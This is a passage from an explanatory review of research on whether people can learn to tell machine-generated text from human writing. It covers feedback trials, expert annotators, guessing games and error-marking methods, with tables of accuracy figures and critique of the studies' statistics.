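Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, combined feedback with a lesson in another randomised trial. The 252 participants, all from the United Kingdom, first judged three practice replies to health questions, one by a person and two by GPT-3.5. Half then learned whether they had been right and saw a copy of each reply with notes pointing out signs such as repeated phrases, details copied from the question, and "possible" and "may" in the same sentence. The other half received no answers or notes.

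Everyone then judged three new replies about either diabetes or back pain. The human-written ones came from a Reddit forum whose moderators verify medical professionals. The researchers removed the model's disclaimers, such as "I am not a doctor", which would have revealed which replies were machine-generated. Training had no detectable effect on accuracy. Participants who had the condition themselves, or lived with someone who did, were no better than the rest.

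Both groups practised on the same replies, so any difference between them would have come from the answers and notes. But each person judged only three test replies, giving about 750 judgements in total. By a rough calculation, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about ten percentage points, but less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a gain of five points, like the one from Clark and colleagues' examples.

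The lesson was also very short. At the pace of the Czech trial, three rounds of feedback would add about four points, even on pairs, so Shulman and colleagues' result is compatible with that trial. Their result does suggest that a few notes on typical flaws don't produce a large improvement, at least when the test covers a different health topic from the practice.

Without feedback, people taught the flaws typical of machine-generated text can end up seeing them in human writing too. Farrell (2025), in *Can postgraduate translation students identify machine-generated text?*, briefly taught 23 students about these flaws before they judged excerpts of Italian prose. Only two students identified the machine-generated excerpts correctly, and the students found most of the flaws in the human writing as well. Half of the students considered the training insufficient.

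Farrell gave the professional translators no lesson, to avoid misleading them with poor material. Of the translators, 16% succeeded, compared with 9% of the students, but the translators also read three complete stories instead of excerpts from seven. Without a group of untrained students, the study cannot show whether the lesson helped, hurt or had no effect.

### What the Czech trial leaves open

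Milička and colleagues measured learning during a single session and did not test people again later, so the improvement may fade quickly. They also never tested the same people after the feedback stopped. People saw each answer only after guessing, so it could help only with later pairs, but they may still have had a labelled pair from a minute earlier fresh in mind.

The researchers generated all the machine-written passages with one prompt and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero, so that it kept to the most likely word. People may have learned to spot habits specific to that model and setting. The trial did not test whether someone who learns to recognise GPT-4o can also recognise a current model, or a text that a user has asked a model to write in an unusual style.

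The results may differ in other languages. Czech makes up less than 1% of the training data of most language models, so machine-generated Czech may contain clues that English text would lack. In Italian, for example, Farrell's translators noticed sentence patterns that seemed to come from English. But the passages were only about 100 words long. A teacher with a whole essay has more evidence to judge from, and longer practice texts might also make the skill easier to learn.

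The participants were not typical readers. Most came from a university laboratory's pool of volunteers and students earning course credit, and their average age was 24. More than 90% had a bachelor's or master's degree as their highest qualification. People with less education or less interest in language might learn more slowly. Excluding inattentive participants probably also made the group more careful readers than average.

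Milička and colleagues suggest that teachers could practise with an adapted version of their software, which is publicly available along with the data. A school could make practice pairs by matching its pupils' older essays with texts from whichever model its pupils now use. Since teachers normally mark one essay at a time, the practice should end with single texts. A test some weeks later would show whether the teachers had kept the skill.

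## Can everyday use of language models take the place of training?

Feedback brought the Czech volunteers to 65% accuracy in a paired choice. A few people with no training in detection do far better on single texts. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found five such people, who all used language models daily or weekly and had experience using them for writing or editing. By majority vote, the five misjudged one article out of 300.

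A school or publisher may not be able to skip the training by recruiting heavy chatbot users. The researchers chose the five partly for their high scores, and studies of larger groups have found little or no link between how often people use language models and how well they recognise machine-generated text.

### The test

Russell and colleagues took 150 articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. They gave a model the title, subtitle and approximate length of each article and had it write its own version. This produced five sets of 60 articles, half of them machine-generated, with an average length of roughly 600 to 800 words.

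GPT-4o wrote the machine-generated half of the first set, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the machine-generated half of the second. For the third set, GPT-4o wrote the articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence, a common way of evading detection software. OpenAI's o1-pro, which reasons at length before it answers, wrote the articles for the fourth and fifth sets. For the fifth set, the researchers also told it how to sound human.

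The evaluators were freelancers from Upwork. They read one article at a time, without its title, and said whether a person or a machine had written it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a paragraph explaining each answer. They evaluated an estimated 8 to 12 articles an hour, and nobody told them which answers were right.

The table shows the results for the first set. The d′ values are calculated from the two rates.

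| | Five experts | Four other evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.3% | 52.5% |
| d′ | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.39 | 4.03 |

The paper also gives the false-alarm rates as 4.0% and 51.7%, but the experts' individual results match the lower figure. The experts' d′ is three times what Ippolito and colleagues' students achieved on text by GPT-2 Large. Long articles and plenty of time may have helped the experts but weren't enough by themselves. The other four evaluators read the same articles and did little better than chance, though they felt almost as sure of their answers.

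### How the researchers found the experts

The search began with five freelancers whose experience with language models varied. Four of them scored close to chance on the first set. The fifth, who edited machine-generated text every day, got 58 of the 60 articles right.

Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth. They recruited ten professional writers or editors who often used language models and had edited their output. The recruits first judged five hard articles from the first set, each of which at most two of the original freelancers had judged correctly. Five recruits got at least four right and went on to judge the rest of the set. Four of them reached the required 90% over all 60 articles and joined the original high scorer.

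The 92.7% hit rate is therefore partly due to selection, because nobody who scored below 90% on those same articles could join the group. Selection also affected the comparison group, which consisted of the four people left after the researchers removed the best of the original five. A fairer comparison would include all ten recruits, but the paper doesn't give the scores of the six who failed to qualify.

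Even so, the experts' skill was real, since someone guessing would have almost no chance of getting 54 of 60 articles right. The other four sets give a cleaner measure because the researchers had already chosen the group. On those sets, the five experts averaged a hit rate of 85.5% and a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, so they were right about 90% of the time.

How common such people are is much less clear. Four of the ten recruits qualified, but with so small a sample, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to three in four. The short trial may have excluded one or two capable people, but all ten recruits were professional writers or editors, so the proportion may well be lower among students who use a chatbot for homework.

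The study also does not establish that using language models made the experts good at recognising their text. Two of the original five freelancers used the models every day. One was the high scorer, and the other, who worked in finance and operations, was among the four who did badly. Russell and colleagues concluded that what matters is using the models for writing. That is a reasonable guess, but at that stage it was based on a comparison of two people.

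Writing or editing for a living doesn't seem to be enough, since the other three weak evaluators all did some kind of writing or editing work. But people with a good ear for style may be more likely both to take jobs editing machine-generated text and to recognise it. Researchers could check whether using language models itself improves detection by testing people before they start writing with them and again some months later, ideally choosing at random who starts first.

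If using language models does build the skill, the kind of use probably matters. An editor who corrects a chatbot's drafts knows where they came from, has to read them closely, and also reads human writing to compare them with. This resembles the labelled pairs in the Czech trial. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe also knows the source of the reply, but has little reason to notice its style.

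### When the model changed

The experts' individual results show how well their skill carried over to other models. Each cell gives the hit rate, with the false-alarm rate in brackets, both in per cent. One article changes either rate by about three percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to sound human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97 (3) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (7) | 90 (23) |
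| Expert 2 | 97 (0) | 80 (30) | 87 (10) | 90 (10) | 87 (10) |
| Expert 3 | 87 (7) | 100 (0) | 93 (0) | 17 (0) | 0 (3) |
| Expert 4 | 90 (7) | 97 (13) | 100 (10) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Expert 5 | 93 (0) | 93 (7) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) | 93 (0) |
| Majority vote | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 97 (0) | 100 (0) |

Expert 2 had the best score on the first set and the worst on Claude's, where they missed six of the 30 machine-generated articles and wrongly suspected nine of the human ones. Russell and colleagues point out that Expert 2 relied more than the others on words that models overuse, and did not know which words Claude overuses. This explains the missed articles better than the false alarms, which were about human writing. Some of the human articles in that set may have been misleading, since Expert 4 also had more false alarms there than on the other sets.

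Having used Claude itself made no obvious difference. Experts 1, 3 and 4 had never used it and caught at least 97% of its articles. Expert 5, the only one who had used it, caught 93%.

Expert 3 identified all of Claude's articles but only five of the 30 by o1-pro, which used contractions and slang that Expert 3 took as signs of a human author. In the last set, Expert 3 called 59 of the 60 articles human. Without feedback, Expert 3 could not discover that contractions and slang no longer reliably indicated a human author.

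A high score on one model's text therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on the next model's. The experts as a group noticed that the task had become harder. Their average confidence fell from 4.39 on the first set to 4.21 on o1-pro's ordinary articles, and in the last set they gave 15% of their answers the lowest possible confidence rating.

The majority vote hides these failures because it needs only three correct answers out of five. Suppose each expert catches 93% of machine-generated articles and their mistakes are unrelated. The vote would then miss about 0.3% of the articles. If one expert stopped recognising any of them, the vote would miss only 2.7%, or less than one article in a set of 30. If a second expert failed too, the other three would all have to be right, and the vote would miss about 20%.

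Luck also helped the experts' majority vote. In the last set, Expert 3 missed all 30 machine-generated articles, and the other four experts missed nine between them. The vote was still perfect because those nine misses were all on different articles. If the four experts' mistakes were unrelated, their misses would be spread out this way a little more than one time in three.

A teacher or editor usually decides alone, so the individual results are a better guide to practice than the panel's. A teacher with Expert 2's error rates on the Claude set would wrongly suspect about eight of 27 honest students. Using a panel of five is safer but expensive. Russell and colleagues paid an average of $2.82 per judgement, or about $14 per article for all five.

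Later accounts tend to describe the panel's vote and leave out the individual experts' results. *Beyond Detection* (2026), an education paper, cites the study as evidence that the expertise was robust across models and unaffected by common ways of disguising machine-generated text. That is true of the panel but not of Expert 3. The paper also argues that if people can learn to recognise machine-generated text, teachers and students should treat doing so as a core skill. The study can't show whether people can learn it, because the researchers didn't train anyone.

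The researchers did collect material that could be used for teaching. Before the last set of articles, they paid each expert $45 for a list of clues, such as favourite words and tidy conclusions, and combined the lists into a guidebook. They then gave o1-pro the guidebook and told it to avoid the habits listed there. Every expert except Expert 3 still identified at least 87% of the resulting articles as machine-generated.

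Russell and colleagues also tested the guidebook on language models acting as detectors. With the guidebook, GPT-4o's detection rate for o1-pro's ordinary articles rose from 57% to 80%, while o1's fell from 40% to 13%. They did not test it on human novices, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. The main experiment also appears not to have been repeated with more people or with models released since 2024.

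### Use of language models in larger groups

Milička and colleagues asked their 254 participants how often they used language models, on an eight-point scale from "every day" to "never". The answers did not predict accuracy, either with feedback (p = 0.40) or without it (p = 0.78). The researchers concluded that everyday interaction with AI does not in itself make people better at recognising its text.

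The data don't support so firm a conclusion. If people at one end of the scale in the group without feedback were right 50% of the time, people at the other end could have been right 32% to 73% of the time, based on the study's confidence interval. That range includes a useful advantage for frequent users, but not one as large as that of the five experts, whose d′ of 3.3 corresponds to about 99% correct in a paired choice. However, even the experts might have struggled with passages as short as the Czech ones.

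The question also covered any use of AI, not specifically use for writing. Among people who received feedback, those who preferred to avoid AI for important writing were slightly more accurate, which conflicts with the idea that writing with AI helps. But this was one of nine statements about attitudes, and the other group showed no such pattern, so the result may be due to chance.

In *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked 390 Japanese participants how often they used language models for writing and had them judge eight comments on government policy, one by a person and seven by different models. Accuracy was close to chance, and the researchers describe the effects of age, gender and frequency of use as minimal.

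This is weak evidence against a benefit, because a participant who answered "machine" every time would have got seven out of eight right. If frequent users were better at telling the texts apart but less inclined to answer "machine", they might score no higher than anyone else.

The data come from a survey first described in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, which reports the answers for each text. Of the participants, 25.6% called o1's comment machine-generated, compared with 42.7% for GPT-4o's and 47.9% for the human-written comment. Like Expert 3, ordinary readers seem to have found o1 more convincing than GPT-4o, although one comment from each model may not be typical.

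Loth and colleagues also asked about familiarity with AI but reported no result for it. They found that people who said they knew more about fake news judged the source of a text more accurately (a correlation of 0.35). But the study included so few human texts that those people may have scored higher because they were more inclined to suspect that any text was machine-generated.

Some small comparisons favour experienced users. In *ArguGPT*, the instructors who knew GPT models did slightly better than the rest, perhaps by chance. Zaitsu and colleagues cite an essay contest in which editorial board members struggled to recognise machine-generated essays, but those who had used language models did better.

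People who work with language models professionally can be very good at identifying machine-generated text, but not every kind of it. The high-scoring evaluators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* were language-model researchers or practitioners judging texts in their native languages. Most of the tests used paired choices, which are easier, and some evaluators saw labelled examples first. The study had no comparison group of people without this background.

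One Italian evaluator recognised news by GPT-4o and a large version of Llama 3 almost perfectly. The evaluator's lowest accuracy was 88%, on news by a much smaller Llama adapted for Italian. Experience did not help with other material. An evaluator who judged 900 tweets in Arabic dialects was right 50.1% of the time, perhaps because the texts were so short. Another, who chose between human and machine versions of Vietnamese Wikipedia text, was right 50.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that models imitate Wikipedia especially well because their training data includes so much of it.

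## Do trained readers attend to form or to content?

In Clark and colleagues' study, crowdworkers explained every judgement in writing. They wrote mostly about form (spelling, grammar, style, tone and format), which was little help in identifying GPT-3's text. Evaluators who had practised on examples wrote more about content (facts, logic, consistency and common sense). Four years later, the five experts in Russell and colleagues' study also explained every judgement in writing. They judged text from much newer models and wrote mostly about form, but they were usually right.

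### Comments before and after training

Clark and colleagues took a random sample of 150 comments from untrained evaluators who had judged GPT-3's texts, and another 150 from evaluators trained with examples. Two of the researchers labelled the reasons given in each comment, so one comment could have several labels. They grouped the labels under form, content and machine capabilities, the last of which covered remarks about what a machine could or could not write.

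| Share of all reasons | Untrained | After examples |
|---|---|---|
| Form | 47.1% | 32.5% |
| Content | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| Machine capabilities | 28.3% | 17.5% |

The training therefore moved people's attention away from form. Before it, 45 of the 150 comments mentioned spelling, grammar or punctuation, and 24 mentioned style or tone. The share of reasons about content doubled, rising by 25 percentage points. Chance can't explain a rise that large, since the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points if each group's comments had about 150 labels.

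The figures are shares of all the reasons given, so the share for form would have fallen even if people had mentioned grammar as often as before and only added remarks about content. The trained evaluators had also just read three explanations by the researchers, one of which criticised a story for being repetitive and going nowhere. Some may have learned what a good comment looks like without judging the texts any differently.

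The examples group paid more attention to content but was still right only 55% of the time. Clark and colleagues warn that a change of focus does not necessarily lead to correct judgements, and they don't report whether evaluators who cited content were right more often than those who cited form. A passage of about 100 words may contain no contradictions for a reader to find, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

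The researchers did not categorize the comments from the other two training groups. The instructions group's comments would have been especially informative, because the researchers had told its members not to rely on grammar. If those comments had changed as much as the examples group's while accuracy stayed at 52%, that would suggest that telling people where to look does little by itself to improve accuracy.

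### Opposite verdicts from the same feature

One evaluator decided that a person had written GPT-3's story about a pirate who prefers family life to the sea, reasoning that a machine wouldn't understand wanting to be with one's family. Others judged the same story to be machine-generated. Clark and colleagues note that evaluators sometimes used the same aspect of the text to reach opposite conclusions. For instance, one reader could take the story's description of its hero as "a good pirate, a noble pirate, an honest pirate" for a storyteller's rhythm, while another could take it for a machine repeating itself.

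Evaluators in the sample cited formality, clarity, and spelling and grammar mistakes both as evidence of human writing and as evidence of machine generation. Some reached the same answer from opposite observations. One thought a missing comma indicated a human author because "a computer would know better", while another thought no bot could have written a text with proper grammar and punctuation. Agreement between untrained evaluators was close to zero, which isn't surprising given how inconsistently they interpreted these features.

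Many of these rules depend on a belief about machines. One evaluator attributed a text to a person "because it talked about love which robots know nothing about". Another reasoned that an article containing quotations must be human, since AI could not yet interview people, but a model can generate quotations without interviewing anyone. Clark and colleagues suggest that training could aim to correct such beliefs. Their training with examples was not designed to do this, but remarks about machine capabilities became less common after it.

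### Reasons and scores in the guessing game

Readers' reasons can be matched with their accuracy in the guessing game RoFT, though not in Clark and colleagues' study. Dugan and colleagues calculated the average score for each reason RoFT players gave for stopping at a sentence.

Players averaged about 2.5 points when they cited a common-sense error, a contradiction, or a sentence irrelevant to the earlier ones. They averaged 1.78 when they cited bad grammar, the lowest score for any reason. The average for all rounds with a stated reason works out to about 2.3. The three highest-scoring reasons were also the three most common, making up almost 60% of the total, while grammar accounted for about 11%. These students were already paying more attention to content than Clark and colleagues' untrained crowdworkers, perhaps because many of them had read the guide to models' errors.

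Part of the difference in points may come from timing. A player can notice bad grammar in the first new sentence, but a contradiction may take longer to appear. The scoring favours late guesses, so a player who always stopped at sentence 2 would average one point less than one who always stopped at sentence 6. The gap between grammar and the best reasons is smaller, at about 0.75 points. Comparing guesses made at the same sentence would show how much of that gap is not due to timing.

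Common-sense errors made up 26% of the reasons players gave for recipes, but only 10% each for news and stories. In a recipe, for example, a player can notice an instruction to crack the eggs after whisking them. Recipes were also easier than news or stories, so the high average for common-sense errors may be partly due to players finding them more often in recipes.

Dugan and colleagues take another result as a sign that the clues players used may have had little to do with style, at least in speeches. For half of the presidential speeches, they gave the model CTRL a code that made it write in the style of political text, and for the other half they chose a code at random. Players scored about 2.17 points either way.

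Players missed at least one clue in the content of news and speeches, where machine-generated sentences introduced fewer new names, such as those of people and places, than human-written ones. The news sentences that players picked as machine-generated had about as many new names as the rest, and the speech sentences they picked had slightly more. In stories, machine-generated sentences introduced more new names than human-written ones, and the sentences players picked also had more than the rest.

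### Why form became useful again

The experts who judged text from chat models had different priorities. Russell and colleagues drew up a list of clues and had GPT-4o sort 1,500 of the experts' explanations by clue, after checking the method by hand on 25 of them. The table shows the six most common clues, with factual accuracy for comparison.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What suggested a machine |
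|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only … but also", and lists of exactly three things |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Hardly any mistakes |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound like the article itself |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, or irrelevant detail |
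| Factual accuracy | 7.2% | False or inconsistent statements |

An explanation could mention several clues, so these shares add up to more than 100% and aren't directly comparable with those from Clark and colleagues' study. Some of the GPT-3 evaluators had treated correct grammar as proof of a human author, while the experts treated it as a sign of a machine because people make more mistakes. The four weaker evaluators in Russell and colleagues' study still associated correct grammar with human authors.

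Form misled readers because GPT-3 imitated it well, while the human-written stories came unedited from Reddit. A reader who took clumsy writing as a sign of a machine would suspect some of the human writers and miss much of GPT-3's output. The model's weaknesses were more often in content.

Chat models make fewer obvious blunders, and their further training has given them recognisable habits of style. The experts therefore looked for recurring words, sentence patterns and cheerful conclusions, whereas the crowdworkers had looked for mistakes. Both kinds of cue count as form.

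Both groups paid attention to word choice, but the experts knew which words models overuse, while the weaker evaluators suspected any unusual or "fancy" word. The weaker evaluators also took a neutral tone as a sign of a machine, which led them to label many human journalists' writing as machine-generated.

The experts also paid attention to content. Judging whether a quotation sounds like a real person requires thinking about its meaning as well as its phrasing. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, which compared human and machine text in nine languages, likewise found clues in both form and content. Machine-generated text often contained formatting symbols and varied less in length and structure. It also gave general information where people gave exact dates, places and names, and in languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Japanese it lacked cultural and religious nuance.

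A vague article may contain no false statements, so a lack of specific detail is a different kind of content clue from the errors that exposed older models. RoFT's players, who mostly judged GPT-2's text, did relatively badly when they gave "generic" as their reason, but the same clue seems more useful with chat models.

### What feedback corrected

People can't always say what they relied on, and they may invent some explanations afterward. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, the Czech trial of feedback, avoided this problem by inferring people's assumptions from their choices. Before guessing which of two passages a person had written, participants said which was easier to read. They found the machine-generated passage easier in about 70% of pairs, but tended to assume that the easier passage was the human one.

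Readers who got no feedback had almost eight times the odds of answering correctly when the human passage seemed more readable than when the machine-generated one did. For readers who got feedback, the ratio was 3.4. The table uses each group's overall score to convert these ratios into approximate accuracies.

| Which passage seemed easier to read | Accuracy without feedback | Accuracy with feedback |
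|---|---|---|
| The human-written one (about 30% of pairs) | 85% | 82% |
| The machine-generated one (about 70% of pairs) | 43% | 58% |

Almost all of the benefit came from the pairs in which GPT-4o's passage was easier to read. People without feedback were wrong on most of these because they assumed a person had written the more readable passage. Feedback weakened this assumption but did not remove it. The difference between the two groups is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

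Milička and colleagues also measured the style of each passage. People without feedback did better when the machine-generated passage was more static than the human one, with more nouns and fewer verbs. They also did better when it was more like prepared than spontaneous language, when its sentences were more closely linked, and when it covered more topics. They apparently expected a machine to write like an official document, which helped them when GPT-4o wrote that way and hurt them when it wrote lively dialogue.

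None of these four features had a statistically significant effect in the feedback group, and the researchers conclude that feedback corrected the stereotypes. The evidence for this is weaker than for readability. For two of the four features, the estimated effects were similar with and without feedback, and by a rough calculation the groups did not differ significantly on any of the four. Feedback may have made people rely less on these stereotypes, but the trial doesn't establish that it did.

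Generality was the only style feature that mattered significantly in the feedback group. These participants did better when GPT-4o's passage was more general and less tied to particular people and things than the human one. This fits the lack of concrete detail reported for other languages, but the result only just reached significance (p = 0.044) and was one of eight the researchers tested.

The old misconception about grammar also appeared in this trial. Before starting, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that AI produces grammatically correct texts. In the group without feedback, each extra point of agreement raised the odds of a right answer by 26%. Among people who received feedback, the belief made no measurable difference, perhaps because they soon saw that GPT-4o's grammar was good.

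### How long a list of clues stays useful

A teacher could hand out the experts' clues as a checklist, but some went out of date during Russell and colleagues' study. One expert noticed that models kept giving invented people the same few names, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's contained an Emily or a Sarah. OpenAI's o1-pro, which was released while the experiments were under way, tended to use the names of real people, so the clue no longer worked.

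Vocabulary also seems to have become a less useful clue. The experts mentioned it in 69.8% of their explanations when they correctly identified GPT-4o's articles, but in 57.1% when they correctly identified o1-pro's ordinary articles. The panel's majority vote was wrong on only one article, o1-pro's piece about the search for a hidden planet in the solar system. The three experts who missed it were the ones who had concentrated most on vocabulary and sentence structure, where they found too little to make them suspicious.

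Memorising a list of suspect words can also mislead readers, because ordinary words such as "delve" and "crucial" appear in plenty of human writing. When the experts mistook human writing for machine-generated text, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word of this kind.

Expert 3 shows how a rule can dominate a reader's judgement. This expert took o1-pro's contractions and slang as signs of a human author. The expert relied on formality most when judging o1-pro's ordinary articles, where it was least reliable, and mentioned it in two thirds of those explanations. Formality never came up in the expert's explanations for Claude's articles or GPT-4o's paraphrased ones.

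The other experts adjusted better to o1-pro by paying more attention to signs of a human author. For instance, they noticed that journalists readily repeat "says", while models use alternatives such as "notes" and "explains". The experts also tended to look for different clues, so when one failed, someone else usually had another. Russell and colleagues suggest training everyone to notice the full range of clues, but did not test this.

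A checklist describes the habits of particular models at a particular time, so its writer has to keep it up to date. With feedback, the trainer can replace the practice texts with ones from a current model and let learners discover what has changed. This advantage is still theoretical, because none of the studies described here trained people with a list or with feedback and then tested them on a later model.

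### Recognising the author and judging the text

Developers originally asked whether readers could recognise machine-generated text because they wanted to know how good the text was. But the two questions can have different answers. Suppose a travel editor reads this invented sentence: "More than a mountain, Kilimanjaro is a vibrant testament to Kenya's natural heritage." The editor notices "vibrant" and "testament" and correctly concludes that a machine wrote it, but misses that Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania, not Kenya. The editor would still get full marks on a test of authorship.

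A second editor who knows East Africa would catch the mistake at once, but couldn't tell from it whether a person or a model wrote the text. A tourist who had seen the mountain from the Kenyan side of the border could easily make the same error. A reader can find the error by knowing the subject or looking it up, but has to know how people and models write to recognise the author.

Russell and colleagues' experts show that people can be excellent at detecting machine-generated text while paying little attention to its factual accuracy, which only 7.2% of their explanations mentioned. The experts did sometimes notice mistakes. One objected that a "quad axel" is not another name for a backflip. But nobody knows how many errors they missed, because the researchers did not check the articles' accuracy, since facts did not seem to be an important clue for the experts.

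The Czech participants found GPT-4o's passages easier to read in most pairs, so text isn't worse just because a reader can tell that a machine wrote it. A reader who marked down everything that seemed machine-generated would judge readability poorly, even if they were good at identifying authors.

Clark and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about how researchers should evaluate language models. They recommend that researchers who must use short tasks with crowdworkers train the workers with examples, which give people realistic expectations and show them how carefully they need to read. They also recommend asking evaluators for their reasons, since evaluators may be judging punctuation when the researcher wants to measure coherence. Finally, they ask researchers to publish their instructions and training, which many papers leave out.

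Clark and colleagues' main recommendation, however, is to rely less on asking people whether a text seems human and more on testing whether it is useful. In one such test, TuringAdvice, people judge how helpful a model's advice is to someone who has described a problem on Reddit. In others, people write stories with a model's help. Clark and colleagues also recommend RoFT because a game may persuade people to read more carefully, though it fits this approach less clearly, since players still have to identify the author.

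### Marking errors instead of naming the author

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) presents Scarecrow, a method in which evaluators look for problems in a text instead of judging who wrote it. They read one human-written sentence from a news article, followed by a paragraph that may come from a person or a model. For each problem, they mark the smallest stretch of words that contains it, assign it to one of ten categories, rate its severity from 1 to 3, and explain what is wrong.

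| Group | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors | Grammar and usage | Cats have positive "emoticons" |
| | Off-prompt | The opening reports record growth in China, but the paragraph reports a 10% fall |
| | Redundant | People remove both clutter and "clutter-filled spaces" |
| | Self-contradiction | A shopping centre sends workers home but won't cut anyone's hours |
| | Incoherent | A husband draws a map on his wife's cheese toast |
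| Factual errors | Bad maths | Half of 500,000 followers is about 4,000 |
| | Encyclopedic | Justin Trudeau is the prime minister of Japan |
| | Common sense | Nearly 100,000 astronauts live and work above the South Pole |
| Reader issues | Needs Google | A named doctor runs a little-known foundation |
| | Technical jargon | "Photovoltaic", for a reader who doesn't know the word |

The last two categories are not errors. "Needs Google" marks a claim that the reader would have to look up, and the researchers told evaluators not to look such claims up, so Scarecrow is not a fact-check. An evaluator who knew the geography would mark the Kilimanjaro example as an encyclopedic error, while one who didn't might mark it "needs Google" or leave it unmarked.

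The training was far more thorough than the few minutes Clark and colleagues gave their crowdworkers. Dou and colleagues paid each worker $40 to complete a course that they expected to take one to two hours. It had an exercise for each category, ten multiple-choice questions and a full practice paragraph. Only workers who scored at least 90 out of 100 could go on to the real task, where they marked more than 41,000 problems in about 1,300 paragraphs.

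Even after this training, each worker found only a small part of what the group found, so the researchers had ten people mark every paragraph. On average, one worker marked 35% of the words that the other nine combined had marked as redundant, but only 9% of those marked as self-contradictory and 3% of those marked as encyclopedic errors. These figures probably understate the workers' skill, because some of the others' marks were mistaken or covered more words than necessary. Still, a single careful reader is likely to miss many factual errors, even when they know a machine wrote the text.

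The workers also didn't know which paragraphs were machine-generated, so their marks can be used to compare models and people fairly. When all the models sampled words in the same way, GPT-3 made fewer encyclopedic, common-sense and coherence errors than the smaller GPT-2 models, and people made the fewest. So GPT-3's text differed from human writing in its content, even though Clark and colleagues' untrained evaluators could not tell the two apart. But these are averages over many paragraphs, and they don't show that anyone could tell whether a person or a model wrote a particular paragraph.

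The difference also depended on GPT-3's settings. When Dou and colleagues had it always choose the likeliest word, with a penalty on words it had already used, its paragraphs contained about as few marked errors as the human-written ones. Even a reader who found every error would struggle to identify the author from the number of errors alone. Human writing had the most passages marked "needs Google", probably because journalists include so many specific names and figures, so a reader who treated unfamiliar claims as suspicious would suspect human writing more often.

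Scarecrow's categories should stay useful longer than a list of words that a chatbot overuses, because a contradiction is an error whichever model wrote it, although newer models may make fewer that an ordinary reader can see. Dou and colleagues did not ask their workers to guess who had written each paragraph, and Russell and colleagues did not ask their experts to find every error. An experimenter could randomly assign people to training in either finding errors or identifying machine-generated text, then test everyone on both skills. Without such a test, a publisher who wants accurate articles has no good reason to choose fact-checkers by how well they identify machine-generated text.
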